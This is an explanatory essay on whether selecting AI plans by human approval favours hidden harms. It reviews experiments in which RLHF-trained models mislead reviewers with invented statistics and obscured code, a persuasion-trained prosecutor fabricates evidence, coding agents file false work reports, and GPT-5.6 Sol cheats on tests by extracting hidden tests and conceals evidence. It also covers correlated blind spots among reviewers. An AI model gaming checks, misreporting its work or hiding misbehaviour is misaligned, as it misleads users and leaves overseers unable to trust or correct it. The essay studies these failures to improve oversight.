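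*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result as an inequality in which evaluation error rises by at least as much as true value falls. In the software example, hiding errors adds 1.5 points of evaluation error and loses half a point of true value. In the hospital example, choosing the ranking over the clinic closure adds 40 points of evaluation error and loses 20 points of true value. The ranking counts as deceptive inflation even though nobody deceived the directors, because the definition doesn't mention intentions.

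The theorem describes the errors behind a wrong choice, but not how often approval leads to one, so it can't establish premise 4 by itself.

### Why good plans might win anyway

Hiding something large takes work, so plans that do it may be rare, as Armstrong granted about siren worlds. Suppose that one plan in ten is good and one in a thousand is a fraud that nobody can detect. If the frauds and the good plans tie for the top score, the directors will pick a fraud only about 1% of the time, however many plans they compare. But if the frauds score higher, their rarity protects the directors only in a small search, since a wide enough search will find one, as in the earlier example of 100 plans.

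This is a good reply to worries about elaborate deception, but hiding a harm takes effort only if the harm would otherwise show. In the department ranking, a half-page summary leaves out nearly all of a plan's effects anyway, so the loss of near-miss reports goes unmentioned without any effort to hide it, whereas preventing that loss would take staff time.

### Is judging easier than making?

People can often judge work they couldn't have produced, which is a broader reason for optimism. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has argued against Yudkowsky that checking a solution is usually much easier than finding one. If he is right, people can hand difficult work to an AI and still control its quality.

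Many tasks are easier to check than to do. Wei gives two examples in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. Sudoku puzzles take a long time to solve and almost no time to check, and a team of engineers needs years to write the code behind a site like Instagram but can quickly check that the site works. Jan Leike, another safety researcher, adds in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that a hint makes judging easier still. People are bad at finding subtle bugs in a large program, but once someone points to a possible bug, they can check whether it is real much more easily. The hospital directors could do the same if anyone mentioned near-miss reports.

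John Wentworth, who also works on AI safety, thinks checking is much harder than this. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he suggests that most of his disagreement with Christiano stems from this question, because easy checking would mean that delegation works in general.

Software offers examples for his side too. Someone who pays a contractor to write part of an app can see whether the app runs, but not whether the code has security holes. Some tools can prove that a program meets a formal specification, but writing the specification can be as much work as writing the program.

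Making something is sometimes even easier than judging it, because the judge can't keep to what they understand, as the maker can. Almost anyone who can program can write a short program that is sure to stop, but it may be impossible to decide whether somebody else's complicated program will ever stop. A reviewer who notices that something is confusing can still ask for a simpler version, but a weekly ranking isn't confusing, so the reviewer wouldn't think to ask.

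The two sides are partly arguing about different claims, because judging something can be easier than making it and still be hard. Buyers may never notice some flaws in their refrigerators. Defenders of Christiano's view reply that this hardly matters unless building a better refrigerator would be easier than noticing the flaws. By the same reasoning, the directors might do better with a flawed plan from an AI than with one they wrote themselves.

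That is a good argument for delegating, but premise 4 is about which of the AI's plans wins. That depends on whether the directors can tell a harmless plan from a harmful one, even if they couldn't have written either. Wentworth's doubts are more relevant here. People can select for the qualities they can check, and those may not include all the ones they need. However, a search that ignores a quality makes it worse only if that quality competes with something reviewers reward.

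### How attention moves to what people measure

Armstrong replies to the optimists that seeming good and being good compete, as with the puppeteer who devotes everything to appearances. Economists have found the same competition among ordinary workers and traders, without any deceit.

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom described one version in a 1991 paper about employees with several tasks. Suppose a teacher is happy to work 40 hours a week for a fixed salary. She spends 30 hours on basic skills, which a standard test measures, and 10 on open-ended projects, which no test measures. She cares how many hours she works but not how she divides them, so she divides them as the school wishes.

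The school now pays a bonus for test scores. The teacher earns more for each hour she moves from projects to basic skills, and she works no harder, so she moves all ten project hours. If the bonus is large enough that she also works two extra hours, the school gets 42 hours of basic skills and no projects. She works hard and reports every score correctly.

If the school needs both kinds of teaching, it may do best to pay no bonus, even though test scores are easy to measure. It could also give the projects to a different teacher, so that the bonus doesn't draw anyone away from them. The problem disappears when working on one task makes the other easier, since a bonus for either then encourages both. An AI planner's candidate plans will tend to score higher if they move staff time to whatever the summary covers, even though the planner has no working hours of its own to divide.

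Suleyman Basak and Alexander Shapiro found a more surprising version in a 2001 paper on financial risk. In their model, a trader must obey a limit on *value at risk*, a common risk measure based on how likely large losses are. In the invented example below, the trader starts with 100, and the chance of ending below 90 must not exceed 5%. The trader can buy any combination of results that costs 100 in total. The third column gives today's price for receiving 1 in that row's kind of market and nothing otherwise.

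| Market | Probability | Price today of 1 | Wealth without the limit | Wealth with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 75% | 0.60 | 125 | 117 |
| Bad | 20% | 0.28 | 71 | 90 |
| Terrible | 5% | 0.12 | 42 | 39 |

The last two columns show the best choices for a trader who values every doubling of wealth equally. Without the limit, the trader ends below 90 a quarter of the time. Protecting against the bad market is enough to comply with the limit. It doesn't require protection against the terrible market, which would cost the most relative to that market's probability because everyone wants money when markets collapse.

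So the trader buys protection against the bad market with money from the other two. The chance of ending below 90 falls from 25% to 5%, but the loss in the terrible market grows from 58 to 61. The risk figure is accurate, but it measures only how often large losses happen, not how large they are. Basak and Shapiro propose limiting the average size of losses instead, which gives the trader a reason to care about the terrible market.

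When two goods compete for limited resources, pursuing only one of them doesn't always leave the world worse off. Neth shows in *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophy paper, that the result can depend on the starting point. In one example, the world's value is the sum of its happiness and its beauty, and resources are too limited to have a great deal of both. Pursuing only happiness leads to 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. That is an improvement if the world started with 2 units of each, for a total of 4, but a loss if it started with 3 units of each, for a total of 6.

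Neth's condition for a loss is that something the measure omits is above its minimum today, and that it matters so much that every possible world with it at its minimum is worse than the present one. A plan that pursues only the measure might therefore benefit a badly run hospital even if it would damage a well-run one.

### When pursuing a proxy helps

Armstrong has also pointed out that a *proxy*, a measure that stands in for a goal, can serve the goal better the harder people pursue it. He calls this *The reverse Goodhart problem*. Take any true value V that falls further and further behind approval as approval rises. It has a mirror image:

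2A − V = A + (A − V)

Wherever V is below the approval score, its mirror image is above the score by the same amount. The department ranking has an approval score of 55 and a true value of 15, so its mirror-image value is 95. That would be the ranking's true value for directors who considered the loss of near-miss reports a 40-point benefit.

In *All I know is Goodhart*, Armstrong gives the example of a nail factory where an AI maximizes the number of straight pieces of metal. As the AI takes over more of the world's metal production, the pieces multiply and real nails become scarce. This would please someone who wanted to maximize twice the number of metal pieces minus nails, but nobody wants that. Armstrong shows that if errors in the proxy were equally likely in either direction, they would cancel, and an AI that knew only the proxy should maximize it. People worry about Goodhart's law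 because they expect the errors to go mostly one way.

Some reverse cases are more natural. Improving life for whoever is worst off can be a proxy for improving the average, and the average can't stay low if the worst-off person keeps doing better. One commenter on *The reverse Goodhart problem* suggests asking whether anything guarantees that the proxy and the goal will stay correlated under unfamiliar conditions. Economic output and human flourishing have risen together in the past, but that doesn't show they would in a world devoted entirely to output. Physics makes an object's mass rise with its number of protons and neutrons, so that link is much more reliable.

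Plans can have hidden benefits too. New booking software might shorten waits and also make the receptionists' work less stressful, and a half-page summary about waiting times could easily omit the second effect. If hidden benefits were as large and as common as hidden harms, and rose with approval in the same way, the two would offset each other. But there are two reasons to expect more hidden harm than hidden benefit. First, visible improvements often use up time or money that was doing some good elsewhere. Second, selecting plans for approval favors summaries that mention good side effects and leave out bad ones, so the hidden effects will tend to be worse than the plan's effects as a whole.

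### Which tasks favor hiding

Whether hiding a harm is easier than avoiding it depends on the task:

| | Solving a sudoku | Building a website | Ranking departments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can reviewers check everything that matters? | Yes | They can check what appears on the screen, but security is harder | No |
| Would avoiding the harm use up something they reward? | No | Yes, programmers' time | Yes, staff time |
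| When does a mistake show? | At once | Possibly not until an attack | After about two years |

Christiano's view fits the sudoku, where a wrong answer is easy to detect. Wentworth's and Armstrong's views fit the department ranking. The two sides can disagree about the website, because anyone can see whether its pages load, but time spent on security delays features that the customer would notice. Outside experts or earlier feedback could make a task more like the sudoku, while a shorter summary would make it more like the department ranking.

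Spare resources matter as well. A commenter on *All I know is Goodhart* imagines a world with room for 20 units of two goods, where each unit of the first is worth 1 and each unit of the second is worth 2. The world starts with 2 units of the first and 10 of the second, for a total value of 22. People pursue only the first good, because the amount of the second has never changed and nobody has noticed that it matters. When they reach 10 units of the first, the total value has risen to 30 and the world is full. After that, each further unit of the first displaces one of the second, until none of the second is left and the total value is 20, less than at the start.

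A hospital with idle operating rooms can likewise shorten waits for surgery for a while by using them, without harming anyone. Once the rooms are full, the same kind of plan has to take staff from other work, and the directors may approve it because earlier plans went well.

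## What experiments show approval-seeking search selects

*Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026), a preprint, is probably the closest test of the argument so far. In its experiments, robots search for plans that score highly with a reward model, and a simulator records how well the robots then do. The simulator calculates a plan's true value at once, whereas hospital directors would wait years to learn it.

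### Robots that search for a high score

Two of the robots, a "cheetah" and a one-legged hopper, have to move forward. In the other main tasks, a robot arm opens a drawer, slides a plate or opens a window. Each robot starts with a *cloned policy*, a program that imitates earlier behavior, such as ten scripted demonstrations of opening the drawer.

The reward model, called the *scorer*, is a small neural network trained on comparisons between pairs of short clips. Crowd workers compared the clips of the cheetah and the hopper. For the arm, a program that sometimes made mistakes supplied most of the comparisons. Bakshi and Bose made the rest by watching pairs of clips side by side in random order.

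The search repeats four steps:

1. The planner makes 256 random variations of the cloned policy's plan for the next 20 steps.
2. The scorer rates each variation.
3. The planner averages the variations, giving more weight to higher scores, and the robot carries out the first step of the result.
4. The planner starts again from the robot's new position.

Gentle search spreads the weight widely, while hard search puts nearly all of it on the top-scoring variations. The table shows *true return*, the simulator's measure of how well the robot did its task.

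| | Cheetah | Hopper | Drawer, 500 synthetic labels | Drawer, 300 human labels | Plate, 500 synthetic labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy, no search | 412 | 502 | 898 | 898 | 1,111 |
| Gentle search | 480 | 468 | 707 | 851 | 950 |
| Hard search | 262 | 356 | 504 | 216 | 436 |
| Hard search, perfect scorer | 980 | 396 | 1,090 | 1,090 | 1,139 |

The largest drop was 76%, from 898 to 216, on the drawer task with human labels. Hard search left the drawer shut in all 20 runs, although the cloned policy had opened it in all 10 of its runs. When a perfect scorer rated plans by their true return, hard search beat the cloned policy on every task in the table except the hopper, which often fell over after the 20 steps that a plan covered.

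The usual check on a scorer did not reveal the problem. Developers hold back some of the labeled pairs and test whether the scorer orders them correctly, and these scorers got 75% to 97% right. The robot never opened the drawer when it used the scorer that got 97%. The held-back pairs show the robot doing quite different things, but the planner chooses among small variations of one plan. Another drawer scorer ordered 88% of the held-back pairs correctly, yet its scores for the planner's own candidates correlated at only 0.07 with their true return.

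### The pairs people couldn't tell apart

The human labels were very good by ordinary standards. When one of the researchers picked one clip as better, the choice matched the true ranking 97.6% of the time. But in 55 of the 300 pairs, that researcher couldn't tell which clip was better.

Bakshi and Bose traced much of the failure to those 55 pairs by retraining the scorer on different versions of the same data. With all 300 pairs in their true order, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. It did equally well when they left out 55 pairs at random, so having fewer pairs wasn't the problem. When they instead left out the 55 undecided pairs and put the rest in true order, the drawer never opened, so the few mistakes in the human labels weren't the main problem either. The scorer had to be trained on the order of the close pairs, which the person hadn't been able to provide.

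Something similar could happen when directors revise a plan. They can easily choose between closing a clinic and ranking departments. But suppose the planner then drafts twenty versions of the ranking, and the important difference between them is whether departments get extra staff for inquiries. If the half-page summaries hardly mention the extra staff, all twenty plans will look equally good to the directors, and their record of good decisions about very different plans won't help them.

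With synthetic drawer labels, the robot failed by lifting its hand into a part of the workspace that the training clips never showed, a position the scorer rated highly. With human labels, it failed by pulling about 10 centimeters short of the handle. In the second case, the scorer's estimate of what the robot actually did fell along with the true return. Bakshi and Bose interpret this as the optimizer's curse, repeated at every step.

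These are only errors, because the robots write no summaries and so can't conceal or oversell anything. Anyone watching would notice that the drawer was shut. The experiment supports the claim that a search can exploit the flaws in a scorer that seems accurate, but it doesn't show that a person who looked at the outcome would miss the resulting harm.

### Where searching helped

On the window task, the robot scored 295 without search and between 375 and 392 with hard search, regardless of how many labels the scorer had learned from. Random changes to the cloned policy's plan did less damage on this task than on the others, and the scorer was better at picking out the good changes.

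More labels helped on some tasks. With 2,000 synthetic labels instead of 500, hard search on the drawer scored 948, better than gentle search. On the plate task, 2,000 labels made no such difference, and hard search scored only 319. Human labels sometimes did better than synthetic ones. For the same 300 plate pairs, hard search scored 1,066 with human labels and 499 with synthetic ones.

Bakshi and Bose also had the robot choose its actions by best-of-N. With a scorer trained on 500 pairs, taking the highest-scoring of 16 candidates on the drawer task gave a return of 530, compared with 755 for taking one at random. With 2,000 pairs, best-of-N did better than random choice for every N they tried. Whether even a small search helps can therefore depend on the scorer's quality.

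Across the tasks, the change in true return roughly followed the formula that Gao and colleagues found for best-of-N. True return rose and then fell for the cheetah and the hopper. For the arm, it fell from the start on the drawer and plate tasks but rose throughout on the window task.

### A rule for how hard to search

Bakshi and Bose derive a limit on search from the size of the scorer's errors. Suppose the planner picks at random among the best k of N candidates, and the scorer's errors across all N have standard deviation σ. The true gain over a random candidate is then at least:

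apparent gain − σ × √(N/k − 1)

The invented example below has 256 candidates whose scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and σ is 0.5.

| Pick among the best | Apparent gain | Largest possible overstatement | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 64 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 16 | 2.0 | 1.9 | about 0 |
| 1 | 2.8 | 8.0 | −5.2 |

A scorer whose errors have a standard deviation (σ) of 0.5 can be almost exactly right about 255 candidates and overrate the remaining one by 8 points. The guarantee therefore improves as the planner becomes more selective, up to a point, and then collapses. If σ is as large as the spread of the scores, no amount of selection guarantees a gain.

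In practice nobody knows σ, so Bakshi and Bose estimate it from 100 pairs of the planner's own candidates. Someone ranks each pair, and c is the share that the scorer orders the same way. If scores and true returns follow bell curves, their correlation is:

r = sin(π × (c − ½))

The rule sets σ to √(1 − r²) times the spread of the scores, and the planner searches only until the guaranteed gain stops rising. If the scorer agrees on 75 pairs, r is 0.71 and σ is 0.71 times the spread. If it agrees on only 50, r is zero and the planner doesn't search.

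When the simulator ranked the 100 pairs, this rule was the safest fix tested. On the drawer and plate tasks, the robot succeeded in every run and kept 86% to 94% of the cloned policy's return. Hard search with the same scorers, trained on synthetic labels, had succeeded in 8 of 10 runs on the drawer task and 6 of 10 on the plate task. With human labels for the drawer task, the rule allowed no search. But the cloned policy alone did better on both tasks, so the rule was safe there mostly because it limited the search. On the window task, the robot lost some of the gain from searching because of this limit.

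The results were more mixed when people ranked the pairs. When one researcher supplied both the original labels and the 100 rankings, the rule allowed too much search, and the drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs. With the other researcher's rankings, it opened in all 10. Both researchers judged about 70% of the pairs to be ties, and the remaining clear cases made the scorer look better than it was. Correcting for ties restored the first researcher's result to 10 out of 10. However, more rankings from the same person can't reveal a mistake that the person and the scorer share.

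Bakshi and Bose acknowledge that the robots are simulated, the scorers are small, the human arm labels come from two people on two tasks, and most figures average only ten runs. They also note that the rule's guarantee covers the choice among candidates at each step, not everything that follows from that choice. They disclose that they used the AI model Claude, under their direction, for the code, derivations and writing.

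### Answers that convinced people

Unlike a robot, a language model can argue for its plan. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training for approval makes a model right more often or only more convincing. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is the standard way to train a model on human approval, usually through a reward model.

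In one task, the model answered a question about a long story by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Reviewers had the story and three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, the model wrote a short program. Reviewers had ten minutes to judge it and could run their own tests. The reviewers were 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program, and they earned more for correct judgments.

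Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model with two reward models, one built for the task and one based on general preferences. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because reviewers in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| Training | Change in approval | Reviewers' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that reviewers accepted, before and after |
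|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. In the first row, reviewers ended up doing worse than chance. They spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and tested them a little more, so reduced effort doesn't explain the result.

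On the questions, training mostly selected overselling. The trained model invented statistics, picked out misleading quotations and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programs were closer to concealment, because they became harder to read while still passing reviewers' tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every reviewer's test but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program failed the first test a reviewer tried, though it passed 58.3% of the full set.

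The experiment does not show that the model meant to deceive anyone. Wen and colleagues tried a detection method based on a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on their own models.

### What went wrong in the question-answering experiment

The question-answering half of this evidence is much weaker than it first appeared. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training code cut the stories off after 482 *tokens* (the word fragments that language models process), though the full stories average about 5,000. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models received none of the story.

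The model therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly, and the reward model couldn't have rewarded it for doing so. When Chandna and colleagues ran the original code, trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the stories again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the study with human reviewers, and they tested only one of the three cases in the table. The code for the programming experiment also cut off about a third of the problems, but they would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of that experiment's result.

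*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes the original team's reply. The team argues that cutting long texts is common in training, and that withholding the story from the reward model imitates the position of people who have no time to check long documents. The original paper did not explain either choice, so readers reasonably took it as evidence about ordinary training with adequate information.

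The two versions of the experiment are useful together for understanding what happens when plans are chosen by their summaries. In Wen and colleagues' version, the reward model read an argument without the story, much as a director reads a half-page summary without seeing the hospital. But the model that wrote the argument had hardly seen the story either, so it could improve its score only by sounding better, whereas a planner can usually improve the plan as well. In Chandna and colleagues' version, the model could earn approval by being right, and it did. Doubters of premise 4 would predict that result, but the reward model in that task could read everything relevant.

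Other evidence that approval rewards the wrong things doesn't depend on this dispute. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects studies in which people favor longer answers and answers that match their existing beliefs. In one, a language model that picked the longer answer matched 57.1% of people's choices on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. That is only a little better than chance, but the preference for length applied to more than 96% of the pairs, so training slightly rewards extra length almost every time, and models trained on preferences do write longer answers. Extra length is usually a mild form of overselling, and readers can see it.

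### Customers who rated the advice too early

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, built a simulated shop in which a chatbot knows the features and prices of three products and the customer has to ask about them. They trained one version of the chatbot on ratings given right after the conversation, and a second version on ratings given after the rater learned something about how the purchase turned out. Another language model played the customer during training.

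They then tested both versions on 200 people. Each person had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and decided whether to buy after talking to one of the chatbots. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and they could return it. The true value was 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if they bought the wrong product. For a suitable product, it was between 0 and 1, depending on how the price compared with that of the cheapest suitable one.

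| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Buyers who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

Customers couldn't tell the two chatbots apart when they gave approval. But those who used the first one would have done slightly better on average by buying nothing. In one example, the first chatbot claimed that two of three televisions had 8K resolution, while the second correctly said that none did.

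The first chatbot mostly oversold, but it also tended to conceal bad features by omitting them or playing them down. The experiment is some of the best evidence that training on approval can make outcomes worse for real people when they see only a description. However, the outcome came within minutes and concerned a feature the customer had asked about. Neither rating would have reflected a harm such as two years of missing near-miss reports.

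### A prosecutor who invents evidence

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, rewarded a model directly for changing someone's mind. The model played the prosecutor in cases from London's Old Bailey, using a fixed list of evidence from each trial. Another language model played a juror and reported the probability of a conviction after each of three messages. The prosecutor's reward was almost entirely the increase in that probability.

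With a stubborn juror who started at 10%, the smaller of the two main prosecutor models raised the probability by 49 points before training and 86 points after it. Its invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six. After training against a neutral juror, who started at 50%, false information appeared in 73% of cases, compared with nearly all cases for the stubborn juror. Making a reviewer harder to convince may therefore lead to more invented claims if the reviewer can't check them.

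The tactics most strongly associated with success included giving false information, misrepresenting real evidence and pressuring the juror. Logical argument also worked. The reward didn't depend on whether the persuasion was honest, so training could favor whichever tactics were easiest to learn.

Wei and colleagues tested whether the model could recognize claims it had invented by asking it whether each one was true. Sometimes it correctly called a claim false, which they count as deception, and sometimes it accepted the claim, which they count as error. During training, the model got worse at recognizing its invented claims even though they became easier to recognize. It made more mistakes when it answered in its role as prosecutor. This fits the earlier suspicion that selection can favor planners that lose track of a problem instead of hiding it.

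The overselling in this experiment was therefore partly deceptive and partly mistaken. Penalizing dishonest tactics reduced it, especially when combined with instructions and honest examples, but teaching the model to spot invented claims didn't reliably help. The experiment's main weakness is that the same language model played the juror and counted the false claims, with no human jurors.

### What agents report about their own work

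Programming agents also summarize their work after finishing it. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) studies false reports, starting from conversations in which a user challenged a claim and the agent admitted it was wrong or unsupported.

A false report can do more damage than a single bad edit because an agent that resumes the task in a new session may have only that report to go on, and so build on work that nobody did. Its own summary will then be false too, even if it accurately describes everything it knows.

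Cases like these show that false reports happen in real use, but not how often. They also leave out every false claim that no user challenged, and those are the most relevant to hidden harm. An agent's admission doesn't settle its motive, because the agent may have hidden a failure, claimed a test result it only expected, or lost track of what it had done. Agents also sometimes apologize for things they got right, so an admission is imperfect evidence even that the claim was false.

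METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found clearer signs of concealment in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that the model works on more than a hundred programming tasks, some of which would take a person a whole day.

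GPT-5.6 Sol often passed the automated checks without doing the task as instructed. In one case, it put code into its trial submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected such cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. The estimate therefore depends on how METR scores those attempts:

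| How METR counts cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its normal practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement, but the gap between the first and last rows shows how much a checker that looks only at results could overestimate the model. The estimated length of the tasks it can complete is more than twenty times greater when every passing score is accepted than when someone inspects how the model got those scores.

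Exploiting a test is different from hiding the exploit from a person. METR reports that the model sometimes concealed its misbehavior, and that incidents OpenAI shared included attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence. Such concealment goes beyond overselling or error, but METR didn't investigate whether training on approval caused any of it. METR also notes that the wording of tasks and instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

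METR finds the result partly reassuring because the misbehavior was fairly open and OpenAI's monitoring caught it. METR would worry more about a future model that showed much less misbehavior, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. Outside testers could get the same results whether a developer had removed all the cheating or only the detectable cheating. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, although METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

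### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have had people approve summaries of long real-world plans and then tracked what the plans did. The recovery experiment by Li and colleagues came close, but its tasks were short. Liang and colleagues revealed outcomes to real customers, but the outcomes were simulated and involved only one purchase. Bakshi and Bose varied how hard the planner searched and knew every true value, but their robot experiments didn't include summaries.

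A direct test might recruit many similar hospitals and have a planner draft a hundred plans for each. Half the hospitals would carry out the plan whose summary their directors liked best, and the other half would carry out a plan chosen at random. Researchers who didn't know which group each hospital was in would spend two years looking for effects, including ones that no summary had mentioned. By the usual statistical standards, the test would need about 128 hospitals to detect a difference of half a standard deviation in true value.

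Comparing the chosen plan with a random one would test the strong conclusion, that the chosen plan is worse. Testing whether hidden harm grows with the number of plans considered would require at least one more group, in which hospital directors chose from only three plans. Few hospitals would agree to carry out a random plan, and some random plans would be unsafe to try. Software would be easier to start with, because developers already approve agents' plans and many bugs appear within months.

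## Independent reviewers and shared blind spots

Until someone runs such a test, the obvious precaution is to ask for more opinions. The directors may not think of near-miss reports, but a nurse, a patient-safety officer or a second AI system might. How much the extra reviewers help depends on whether they overlook the same harms.

### Five reviewers and 10,000 plans

Reviewers are *independent* if, when one misses a harm, the others are no more likely than usual to miss it. Having several reviewers doesn't guarantee independence. Five managers who never compare notes can all overlook near-miss reports because they had similar training and read the same half-page.

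Suppose a search turns up 10,000 high-scoring plans, each with a harm that the directors have missed. Five more reviewers look at every plan, and a single objection stops it. Each reviewer misses one harm in five. If their misses are independent, the chance that all five miss a given harm is 0.2^5, or 0.032%, so about 3 of the 10,000 plans get through.

Now suppose 5% of the harms are invisible to every reviewer. Each reviewer still misses one harm in five overall, so each must be slightly better at spotting the rest.

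| Reviewers | Harmful plans that pass, independent errors | Harmful plans that pass, 5% of harms invisible to all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 400 | 737 |
| 3 | 80 | 537 |
| 5 | 3 | 501 |
| 10 | almost none | 500 |

When reviewers share blind spots, adding more of them after the third hardly helps. Testing reviewers one at a time would not reveal the problem, since each catches 80% of the harms whether or not they share blind spots. Comparing them in pairs reveals it only weakly, because the correlation between two reviewers' errors is 0.21, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical.

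The result also depends on how the directors combine the verdicts. If they follow the majority, a plan passes when at least three of the five reviewers miss its harm, and even independent reviewers let 579 harmful plans through. Giving every reviewer a veto is safer but stops more harmless plans. If each reviewer wrongly objects to one harmless plan in ten, five independent reviewers with vetoes reject 41% of harmless plans.

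### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers faced the same question long before language models. One way to make a critical program more reliable is to have separate teams write it from the same specification, run all the versions and use the majority output. The calculations supporting this method assumed that the versions would fail independently.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

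Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst succeeded more than 99% of the time. But on 1,255 tests at least two programs failed together, about ten times as often as their individual failure rates would predict if the failures were independent, and on two of those tests eight programs failed.

Students at both universities made the same mistakes. For example, when the program had to check whether three points lay on a straight line, more than one student tested whether the angle at one of the points was zero and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a straight line. About half of all the faults affected two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that testing removes individual slips and leaves common misunderstandings behind. Several reviews of a plan could similarly leave behind the harms that people tend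 to miss together.

Supporters of the method criticized the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately. Some of the data do favor the method, since no more than eight of the 27 programs ever failed together, and a majority vote of all 27 would have been right on every test. But a real project would probably have only two or three versions, so one shared mistake could decide the vote.

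### Language models that fail together

An AI company could ask models from several other companies to review its planner's proposals. This is cheaper than hiring five experts. The models had different developers, but they may have learned from much of the same text.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random choices. On another set of questions, most with ten options, pairs drawn from 349 models did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. Some of this agreement may occur because certain wrong answers are tempting, but a second reviewer is supposed to catch tempting mistakes.

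More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern among 130 models, using a measure of similarity that corrects for how often two good models agree because both are right.

Goel and colleagues also had nine models grade written answers from 39 models without an answer key. Every judge gave higher grades to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers adjusted for those models' accuracy. So a planner that overlooks incident reports may get its best grades from a reviewer that also overlooks them.

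These comparisons mostly used multiple-choice questions, and the models are now old. Three papers from 2026 measure how much a group of AI judges adds:

- Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither.
- Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two answers.
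- *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge set-ups to check product labels for online shopping.

All three convert a group of judges into an equivalent number of independent ones. If n judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, the formula is:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

| Judges | n | ρ | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models, Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five small models with two prompts each, Hossain and colleagues | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
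| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, Hossain and colleagues | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Judge set-ups in *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.39, even a thousand judges are worth fewer than three independent ones.

In Kohli's experiment, the majority vote of nine judges was right 72% of the time, while independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, but fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent. Some of these errors may be reasonable readings, because Kohli defined the correct answer as the one most of 100 people gave and deliberately included many questions on which people disagreed.

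The three frontier models in the table come from different companies and were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors overlapped more than the small models' errors did. Hossain and colleagues found that models from different companies were about as correlated as three Gemini models from Google. Frontier and small models shared few errors with each other, so a mixed group had a higher effective number, 3.8.

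A higher effective number doesn't always mean better decisions. The mixed group's majority was right 91.5% of the time, whereas the three frontier models alone reached 93.3%. On a set of safety comparisons, where the frontier models were much less accurate, mixing raised accuracy from 68.0% to 71.3%. Although the 21 judges in *SynthAVE* were equivalent to only 2.6 independent ones, together they did better than any single judge.

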